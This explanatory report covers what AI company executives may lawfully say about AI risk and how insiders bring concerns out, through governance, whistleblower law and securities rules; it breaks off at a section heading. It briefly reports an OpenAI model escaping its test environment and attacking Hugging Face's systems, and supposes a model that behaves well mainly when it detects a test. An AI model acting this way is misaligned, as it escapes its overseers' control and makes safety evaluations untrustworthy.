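# What AI company executives can say about AI risk, and how insiders bring concerns out

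## Who speaks for an AI company, and what insiders know

A handful of companies train the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers and researchers call them frontier developers, though each statute sets its own threshold. The names that come up most in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their executives often speak about the dangers of AI in interviews and essays, before legislators, and in documents for investors, and listeners take their words as the company's. A chief executive who warns that AI might cause a catastrophe is also telling customers, rivals, regulators and shareholders about his own product, so he has reason to choose his wording with all of them in mind. His private view may be more or less pessimistic than his public statements. His employees may also know facts relevant to the danger that they have no authority to publish.

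In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that many executives and senior researchers pick sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Two colleagues who were still at the company supported him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. All three worked at one company, and Coxon's remark about executives is second-hand evidence of what other people believe. Weighing such a claim, or deciding whether to make one, starts with knowing who holds which position and what that position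 lets them see and say.

### Whose words count as the company's

A company's directors form a board that oversees the business. At most companies, shareholders elect them. A director acting alone normally cannot commit the company to anything, and the chair usually speaks for the board. The board appoints the officers, who are senior managers such as the chief executive, the president and the finance chief. Officers speak for the company as part of their job, so courts and investors generally treat what an officer says about the business as the company's own statement. Directors and officers owe the company and its owners a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty.

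Employees speak for the company only when that is part of their job, as it is for a press officer, or when someone with authority has asked them to. Contractors sell the company their services and usually speak only for themselves.

A person has a representative role when listeners take their words as the company's. A person speaking in a personal capacity speaks for themselves and not for their employer. Anyone can claim to do that, but listeners accept the claim more readily from some people than from others. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company published a message from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (reprinted in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). That was clearly a company statement. Hubinger wrote "I personally think"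 before giving his 10%, and few readers would take the figure for Anthropic's official estimate. If Amodei had written the same words, readers would have been much more likely to treat the figure as official, despite the disclaimer.

Some of the people who know most about a model's dangers are outsiders whom the company does not pay. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates of stronger legal protection for insiders, says that outsiders do much of the serious testing. These testers, some of them unpaid academics, depend on access that the company can withdraw. The bills examined in the piece would not protect anyone whom the company does not pay.

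### Who owns and governs the five companies

A company's duties depend on its ownership. A company with publicly traded shares must report to investors on a fixed schedule and is accountable for what it tells them. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

OpenAI is still private. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can appoint and replace all of its directors (OpenAI, *Our structure*). When this arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. Sam Altman is chief executive and sits on the Foundation's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees safety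 practice across the group, and the Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was delaying a share listing amid worries about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company could be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

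Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Two individual shares determine who governs the company. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trust choose four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal noted in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The other belongs jointly to the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,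 Elon Musk*. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

Employees other than the co-founders also get a class of Anthropic shares that votes on a few limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good general governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October 2026 give this view some support: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

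Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. The head of Google DeepMind therefore speaks for part of a much larger business and ranks below the officers who answer to Alphabet's shareholders. Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, under British employment law. Meta is also publicly traded, and Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive and chairman and holds most of its shareholder votes.

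xAI changed hands in 2026. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO filing shows $4.3B quarterly loss, Musk's grip on voting power*, and SpaceX, a Texas corporation, then listed its own shares on 12 June. AI now brings in more revenue than any other part of SpaceX, $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. Musk is chief executive and controls about 82% of the votes. The owner may change again, since committees of independent directors are studying a merger with the carmaker Tesla, as Engadget reported in *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*.

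For an insider, the practical difference is who can overrule the chief executive. An OpenAI employee who goes over Altman's head can reach a foundation that can replace the company's directors. At Anthropic, the trust picks most of the board. At Meta or SpaceX, an employee who goes over the chief executive's head reaches a board whose members depend on his votes.

### What insiders can see

Outsiders first see a model on the day of its release, along with the company's own safety report. By then staff may have worked with the model for months. They have seen unreleased versions and the full test results, including those from tests rerun after a bad score. They know about incidents, such as a model taking an action no one had authorised, and about security, such as whether a thief could copy the model. Some also know why the company released the model when it did, including who objected, what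 answer they got, and whether a rival's launch date influenced the decision.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could examine the traces on its own machines, but only the staff and records at OpenAI could show whether anyone at the company had doubted the test environment beforehand. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had spotted the danger in advance and told a government body.

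The limits of insiders' knowledge depend on their position. An engineer may read raw logs and never learn why the executives approved a release, while a director may hear the reasons but see only a summary of the tests. Access also helps more with observations than with forecasts. Someone who has used an unreleased model can give good evidence about what it did last week. If the same person predicts whether AI will kill everyone within ten years, they have better information than most people but no way to check the prediction. Axios called the September warnings vague and impossible to validate but still thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does, and both judgements seem right.

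### Four kinds of concern

What an insider can do with a concern depends on the kind of concern. The example here follows four people who work at Norhaven, an invented frontier developer.

The clearest case is a breach of law. Suppose a statute gives Norhaven fifteen days to report a serious safety incident to a state office. An engineer sees the deadline pass and hears a manager relabel the incident as a routine bug. The engineer can report this to the authority that enforces the statute. This is whistleblowing in its ordinary sense, an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The law is also most likely to treat this kind of report as a protected disclosure, which means the employer may not punish the engineer for making it.

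A breach of the company's own published commitment is harder to classify. Norhaven has promised on its website that an outside group will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. A product manager learns that the latest model went on sale two weeks before the group began testing. She can make a strong case inside the company by citing Norhaven's own promise, and a journalist could check that promise against the dates. Whether a regulator can act depends on whether the promise has legal force, which it sometimes does. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, requires the largest of them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A false statement to investors can also be unlawful, whatever its subject. She would do well to check whether either rule applies before choosing where to take her concern.

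An insider may also find a danger that breaks no rule. Suppose a Norhaven researcher finds that an unreleased model behaves well mainly when it detects a test, and Norhaven's engineers already use this model to write the company's software. No statute forbids that, and no published promise covers it. He can raise it internally, or with an outside evaluator if Norhaven has one. A regulator might listen, but his legal protection would be uncertain. Sayidali and colleagues write that most US state laws protect only reports of legal violations. Where SB 53 protects warnings about a danger, the danger must be on the scale of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This gap in protection was a main complaint of the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. A bill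 from Senator Chuck Grassley, still before Congress in August 2026, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

The last kind of case is a disagreement of judgement. A policy analyst at Norhaven has read the same test results as the executives and accepts them as accurate. She thinks the company should wait six months before release, but the executives believe a less careful rival would take advantage of the delay. Nobody has hidden anything, and a regulator has nothing to investigate. She can argue her case inside the company, sign an open letter or resign. If she speaks publicly, her credibility will depend on her reasons and her reputation.

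Real concerns often mix these kinds. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) describes a danger but no broken rule. How alarming this is depends on judgement, and his colleagues may disagree. He posted the statement on X, which was a natural place for it.

### Exit, voice and the costly signal

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation one objects to. Voice means staying and trying to change it, by anything from a word with a manager to open protest. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps a person from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work. Managers pay more attention to someone who might leave, but the people who care most are often the first to go, and the organisation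 then loses its best critics. Staying can also weaken dissent. Hirschman described American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in government, where their superiors came to expect their dissent and discount it.

He also saw that some harms still affect people after they leave. A customer who stops going to a bad restaurant no longer has to eat its food, but an employee who leaves an AI company because its models might cause a catastrophe faces the same risk as before, with less influence over it and less information about it. Departing employees therefore often try to combine exit with voice, by resigning and saying why.

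A resignation can also persuade where words alone would not, because it is a costly signal: an act that would be expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for job applicants who use education to prove their ability. Let *b* be what a speaker gains if others believe him, and *c* the cost of the act to him, after subtracting any relief he gets from acting on his conscience. The act separates sincere speakers from insincere ones when

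*c* (sincere) < *b* < *c* (insincere).

An act is evidence of sincerity if it has drawbacks that only a sincere person would accept. A chief executive's words often fail this test. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI argue that dire warnings raise the companies' valuations and invite rules that favour them. If they are right, an insincere executive has little or nothing to lose by giving such a warning.

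Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 comes much closer to passing. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares or share rights he had already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity because he could expect to lose the equity when he refused. It doesn't show whether he was right about the danger.

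How much staff risk financially by such an act also depends on whether the company is private or publicly traded. Staff at a private company often need its permission and help to sell their shares, which Sayidali and colleagues regard as a source of leverage over them. Anthropic's listing reduced that leverage a little. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, though most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

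The table lists the six main routes. In it, "confidentiality" means a contractual promise not to reveal the company's non-public information, and "retaliation" means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern.

| Route | Who hears the concern | What the speaker puts at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | A manager, a compliance office, the board or its safety committee | Standing and promotion; anonymity, if few people knew the facts |
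| Regulator | A public authority with power over the subject | The job, if the employer retaliates and the law does not protect the disclosure |
| Evaluator | Outside testers with access to the company's models or staff | A breach of confidentiality, if the facts go beyond what the company agreed to share |
| Press | A journalist, then the public and the employer | The job, a lawsuit over confidentiality, exposure as the source |
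| Open letter | The public, legislators and colleagues elsewhere | Future work in the industry, for those who sign by name |
| Resignation | The employer; the public only if the person explains | Salary, shares not yet earned, access to further facts, and sometimes vested equity |

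## What binds an executive who speaks about risk

American company law does not forbid executives to warn about their own company's product, and securities law punishes false reassurance far more readily than honest alarm. People often say that the head of an AI company sounds calmer in public than colleagues say he is in private because his duty to shareholders bars him from frightening them, but that explanation is mostly wrong. The law does limit when and to whom an executive can speak, and it sometimes requires the company to disclose a danger its executives would rather not mention. Much of the remaining reluctance to speak comes from custom and money.

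Suppose the chief executive of Norhaven, the invented developer, sincerely believes there is a 25% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity and destroys Norhaven too. In public, she could say "25%", "some risk", or "we are confident it is safe", or she could say nothing.

### What she owes the company

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' and officers' duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are incorporated in Delaware, and Norhaven can be too. Its chief executive owes a duty of care, to inform herself before she decides, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests ahead of her own. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that a decision was sound if the people who made it were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A decision to publish a warning is easy to defend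 under these standards, because customers handle a product more carefully when they know what it can do, and a company that warned early is better placed in court after an accident.

The best support for the popular view comes from two older cases. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's supreme court ordered Henry Ford's company to pay a dividend after Ford said he wanted to spread the benefits of his business more widely. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of the website Craigslist had adopted to protect its public-service culture from a minority shareholder. In both cases, the people in control openly put another purpose ahead of shareholders' returns and used the company's powers to pursue it. These cases could be used against Norhaven's chief executive if she shut down a profitable product for humanity's sake and admitted that shareholders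 would never gain from it, but saying "25%" gives away nothing that belongs to the shareholders.

Delaware law favours candour towards shareholders. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), the state's supreme court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information about the business breach their fiduciary duty, even if they are not asking for a vote. Industry practice also suggests that executives are not banned from discussing AI risk. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

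The duty of loyalty restricts what she can say about confidential facts. An officer may not disclose the company's non-public information for her own purposes, and that includes unpublished test results and security weaknesses. A chief executive has more freedom here than anyone else, because the board normally lets her decide what the company publishes, while a researcher's freedom depends largely on his contract. Her 25% is a belief rather than a company secret, though the test results that led her to it may well be secret until Norhaven chooses to release them.

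A duty of oversight also applies to what she tells the board. It goes back to a 1996 Delaware case about the healthcare company Caremark. Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* summarises the line of cases as requiring directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and to respond to the "red flags" it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's central risk. A lawyer could make much the same argument about model safety at Norhaven.

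In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) expressly extended this duty to officers. Shareholders had alleged that the company's head of human resources ignored red flags about sexual harassment, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claim. He reasoned that a board depends on officers for timely information. An officer's duty usually covers his own department, but a chief executive's covers the whole company. The law firm O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) says the ruling clarified earlier law, which is probably right, though no Delaware court had stated officers' duty so plainly before.

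If alarming test results lie behind her 25%, Norhaven's chief executive has to report them to the directors, but this duty does not require her to tell the public. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness. JD Supra's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses* recounted that, five weeks after the ruling on officers, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors for lack of facts suggesting bad faith. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risk. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery distinguished failing to notice lawbreaking from failing to predict a market. The duty therefore might not cover a danger that involves no rule-breaking. Statutes such as California's SB 53 narrow this gap by making some published safety promises binding.

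Two changes in 2025 made such suits harder. In Delaware, shareholders who inspect a company's records before suing can now usually see only formal documents such as board minutes, so a worried email between executives is harder to obtain. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, up to 3% of the stock, that shareholders must own to sue on the company's behalf. Few investors in a company as large as SpaceX could meet a 3% threshold.

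### If the company is a public benefit corporation

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This further weakens the claim that shareholders forbid warnings. A board that let its chief executive publish her 25% estimate could cite the statute and say it was weighing the interests of everyone who might die.

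However, the balancing duty does not *require* a warning. The statute protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. It gives the public no right to sue. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, but at a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the roughly $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic's first day of trading, 2% would be about $40 billion, so the listing made many more investors eligible to bring this kind of suit.

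The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in October 2025. It agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

### When a stated belief misleads

Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud provision of federal securities law, protects people who buy and sell securities. It forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with a purchase or sale, or to omit a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. A speaker violates the rule only if they knew the statement was misleading or were reckless about whether it was. The rule also covers private companies. Norhaven sells shares in funding rounds and arranges for employees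 to sell theirs, so its chief executive's public remarks may reach buyers long before any public listing.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court told judges in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh the probability against the magnitude. If Norhaven is worth *V* and the catastrophe would wipe it out, a 25% chance means an expected loss of *V*/4. If that 25% is spread evenly over twenty years, the annual chance is 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4%, and an investor who plans to sell after five years faces about a 7% chance of losing everything, which is still large. Norhaven's lawyers could reply that investors already know about the danger because AI researchers have warned of extinction for years. That defence is reasonable for the general danger but much weaker for evidence from Norhaven's own unpublished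 tests.

Her 25% is an opinion, and the leading judgment on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors in its registration statement (the same kind of filing as Anthropic's Form S-1) that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that Omnicare's statement was false because its belief had turned out to be wrong.

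Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court rejected that argument but left three ways in which an opinion can create liability:

- The speaker does not hold it. "I believe our TVs have the sharpest picture" is an untrue statement of fact about the speaker's own mind if she knows that a rival's are sharper.
- It contains a false fact. If she adds that the picture is sharpest "because we use a patented technology", the company had better have the patent.
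- It leaves out facts about its basis, so that a reasonable investor gets a wrong idea of how she reached it. "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead if the company never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite.

The last of these matters most for AI safety, because it can apply even when the speaker is sincere. Suppose Norhaven's prospectus says "we believe our models are safe" and, in this version, the chief executive does believe it. The sentence could still mislead if nobody ran the relevant tests, or if most of the safety team concluded otherwise. But Kagan wrote that if six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior colleague doubted it, leaving out his doubts would not make the opinion misleading, even if he later proved right. So a company has not necessarily deceived anyone when its public statements never mention an employee's objection.

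Kagan also noted that a precise statement implies more careful checking. An executive who says "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have counted them, while one who says "enough supply to meet demand" seems to have checked less closely. Similarly, "25%" may sound like the output of a model. Norhaven's chief executive can address this by saying that the figure is her judgement and was not calculated. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, for which the law does not require proof of intent, but federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

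The U.S. Supreme Court considered her fourth option, silence, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the sulphur in such fuel. Macquarie did not disclose how much of its business this threatened, although Item 303, a rule of the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), required companies to discuss known trends of that sort. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5.

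The Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under that part of the rule for a "pure omission". Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the Court's definition of the term, which is saying nothing where the silence has no particular meaning. Investors can still sue over a half-truth. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth. The SEC can still punish a company that omits information its disclosure rules require.

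Describing a problem as merely possible can be a half-truth if it has already occurred. The federal appeals court that covers California has allowed suits against Alphabet and Facebook over warnings that a data problem could harm the business, when investors alleged that the problem had already occurred. In November 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question. An AI company faces the same difficulty if it says "Our models may act outside their instructions" when they already have.

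### During a share offering

Two further sets of rules apply when Norhaven decides to sell shares to the public. The first requires the registration statement to describe the material risks of the investment, and buyers can sue if it omits one or says something false. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the Court contrasted this liability with Rule 10b-5. Norhaven would be liable without proof of intent, but directors and the officers who sign, including the chief executive, can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. Norhaven must disclose the danger, but it needs to include the chief executive's personal estimate of its probability only if the document would be misleading without it.

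The other set of rules limits publicity, and lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". Before a company files its registration statement, it generally may not offer the shares to the public. Between filing and the SEC's clearance, it can make written offers only in approved forms. An "offer" can include an interview that stirs up interest in the company. Norhaven can keep giving customers the factual information it has always given them, but for a company not yet listed, that exception does not cover forecasts. An interview in which the chief executive says "25%" is unlikely to persuade many people to buy shares, but the legal risk grows if she spends the rest of it describing how powerful the next model will be.

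A breach can delay the offering and may let buyers demand their money back. The rules do not forbid any particular opinion, and a company can often remedy a breach by adding the statement to the prospectus. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's 2004 offering, Google added the interview to its filing.

These rules may soon change. In May 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome reform of publicity rules that the agency had not updated in more than twenty years, as Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported. He called them a "spider web", according to Free Writings' *Chair Atkins Previews Additional Potential IPO and Communications Rules Changes* (2026). So far the SEC has only asked for comments on these rules.

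A formal proposal from the same month could matter more for AI risk. It would let companies of any size with less than 60 months of public reporting omit risk factors from their annual and quarterly reports, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates*. Anthropic and SpaceX could then leave those sections out until about 2031. The existing requirements stand until the SEC adopts final rules, which the law firm A&O Shearman, writing in late November, expected early in 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

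### After listing

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") governs what a listed company's senior people say between its scheduled reports. If a director, an executive or a press officer gives material non-public information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly, normally within 24 hours. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

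So Norhaven's chief executive cannot tell a fund manager at dinner that she puts the risk at 25% if she has only said "some risk" on stage. She can publish the 25% figure and then repeat it to the fund manager, because it is already public. Regulation FD concerns unequal access to information and does not require her to reveal her beliefs.

Listing also gives her some protection. Since 1995, federal law has shielded a listed company's forecasts from many private suits if meaningful warnings accompany them. The law does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering or by a private company. This protection is one reason to expect Anthropic and SpaceX to keep publishing risk factors even if the SEC stops requiring them.

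An executive who knows material facts about the company may not trade its shares until those facts are public. A chief executive who keeps material test results secret and sells her stock could face an insider-trading case, even if *Macquarie* allows her to withhold the results.

### Speaking "in my personal capacity"

The SEC's case over Elon Musk's posts about Tesla, the carmaker he runs, suggests that a chief executive would still face most of these constraints if she said she was speaking only for herself.

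On 7 August 2018 Musk posted on his personal Twitter account that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." According to the SEC's complaint (2018), he consulted no director, employee or adviser beforehand. A week earlier he had met representatives of a foreign state's investment fund for 30 to 45 minutes, and no one there had discussed a price. On 2 August, when he first put the idea to the board, he thought a deal had about a 50% chance. Yet on the 7th he told his followers that investors had confirmed their support and that only a shareholder vote remained. Tesla's shares closed almost 11% higher that day.

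Musk posted from his own account, but the SEC had good grounds for treating the posts as Tesla's news. In 2013 Tesla had told investors it would announce material information through that account, and its finance chief had called Musk a "spokesman" for the company. Twelve minutes after the first post, Tesla's head of investor relations texted Musk's chief of staff asking whether it was "legit". In the SEC's announcement of the charge (2018), an enforcement director said a chief executive's duty to be accurate applies with "equal force" on social media.

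Musk and Tesla settled within days without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's settlement announcement (2018) lists the terms: each paid $20 million, Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, and Tesla had to supervise his communications. The SEC had charged Tesla separately for having no procedures to check whether his posts were accurate. The court's judgment that October required Musk to get approval before publishing anything that could be material to shareholders, according to a later SEC filing in *SEC v. Musk*.

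Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the SEC's full case, and in 2023 a jury in San Francisco found Musk not liable to investors who sued over the same posts. Tesla had also designated his account as an official channel. If Norhaven has never done that, it has a somewhat better argument that a personal essay by its chief executive is not a company statement. That argument helps her much less, because Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person", so she can be liable for her own words whether or not they count as Norhaven's.

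A disclaimer works better the further the subject is from the company's business. Few of a carmaker's shareholders would trade on its chief executive's private view on AI and extinction. A disclaimer works less well for an executive at Norhaven, whose whole business is AI.

### Custom and commercial pressure

Around an offering, lawyers often advise a "quiet period" much stricter than the law requires, because silence is easier to supervise than careful speech. Many listed companies also have lawyers review an executive's speeches and posts. A chief executive who ignores their advice does not necessarily break the law, but she may make a lawsuit more likely.

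Money is a stronger constraint. If a risk estimate of "25%" frightens customers or lowers the share price, employees who hold stock lose money along with the investors, and a rival may hire those employees. The board can also dismiss the executive, even for a lawful statement. Dismissal is little threat at Meta or SpaceX, where the chief executive controls most of the votes. An executive there who says "I can't talk about that" is more likely to be following advice or protecting the business than obeying a board.

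### Four statements at three stages

No court appears to have applied these rules to an executive's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, so any conclusion about the four statements is an interpretation of general law.

"25%" is the safest of the three spoken statements in substance because it is what she believes, but when she says it and to whom can still cause problems. If her estimate later rises to 50%, she should stop repeating the old figure.

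The meaning of "some risk" depends on context. After several pages on how a model might escape control, investors would read the phrase as a summary. During a cheerful product launch, they might take it to mean "very little risk", and an executive who privately puts the risk at 25% would know that. A court might also find the phrase too vague for any investor to have relied on, which helps explain why executives often use it.

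Whether the statement "We are confident it is safe" is accurate depends on what "it" means. The chief executive can sincerely think that this year's model is safe to use and that the systems of the next decade carry a 25% chance of catastrophe. The statement may be accurate if she makes clear that she means this year's model and the tests support her. If listeners would take "it" to mean AI development as a whole, the sense used in the table, she is misstating her own belief. A shareholder who sued would still have to prove a loss, most likely from a fall in the share price when her real opinion came out.

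| Statement | Private company | During a share offering | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25%" | Lawful, if she has a real basis for it | Lawful in the prospectus; an interview may break the publicity rules | Lawful, if investors all get it at the same time |
| "Some risk" | Usually lawful; a half-truth if the context makes the danger sound small | Riskier, because buyers of the shares need not prove intent | Usually lawful; a half-truth if the harm has already begun |
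| "We are confident it is safe" | Fraud if it misleads people who buy shares; may also break consumer-protection law | Unlawful in the prospectus, and potentially fraud anywhere else | Potentially fraud, with many more investors able to sue |
| Nothing | Lawful towards the public; she must still take red flags to the board | Lawful in interviews; the prospectus must describe material risks | Usually lawful for her; the company's reports must cover what the SEC requires, and she may not trade on secret facts |

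## How one company states the same risk to different audiences

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic described the dangers of AI to the public, investors and legislators. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in an essay that the industry must slow down. The company told investors in its prospectus how those dangers might hurt its business. It also privately circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government halt a model only if a disaster was imminent and a federal judge agreed.

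The essay and the prospectus differ about as much as personal essays and legal documents usually do. The bill is harder to reconcile with the essay because it would have made a dangerous model difficult to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill after critics objected. But these differences don't show that Amodei privately believes something other than what he writes.

### The essay

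Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, days after Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, as Mint noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He writes in the first person and includes Anthropic among the companies that must change: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

His first reason is that AI has begun helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". His second reason is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the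 entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting model training. He adds in a later passage, quoted by The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily.

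Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on rivals and governments, so the essay's warnings are much stronger than the commitments Anthropic made in it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described readers' reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to the complaint that pacing is nowhere near enough. The timing gave some support to the suspicion about marketing, because Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft prospectus.

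### The 25% figure

Amodei gave his best-known estimate a year before the essay, on stage at an Axios summit in Washington in September 2025. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He gave no timeframe and did not define the bad outcome.

Amodei's older range of 10% to 25% comes from an October 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, where he estimated the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included people and states misusing AI, conflict that AI might provoke, and faults in the models themselves. Nolan describes the range as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", which is narrower than what Amodei said, because a civilisation-wide catastrophe could leave most people alive. His 25% therefore does not show that he is more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% refers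 to the death of all humans within a decade.

Amodei has since objected to reading such numbers as a sign that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls this "fundamentally the wrong way" to think about the risk. He argues that the danger depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small.

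A person can hold both views at once. Let *q* be the chance that developers and governments choose well, *g* the risk if they do, and *b* the risk if they don't. The overall risk is then

*p* = *qg* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone believes good and bad choices are equally likely, and that the risk is 2% after good choices and 48% after bad ones. The overall risk is then 25%. That person could truthfully tell one audience "25%" and another "very small, if we choose well," and the second audience would probably feel much safer.

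### The prospectus

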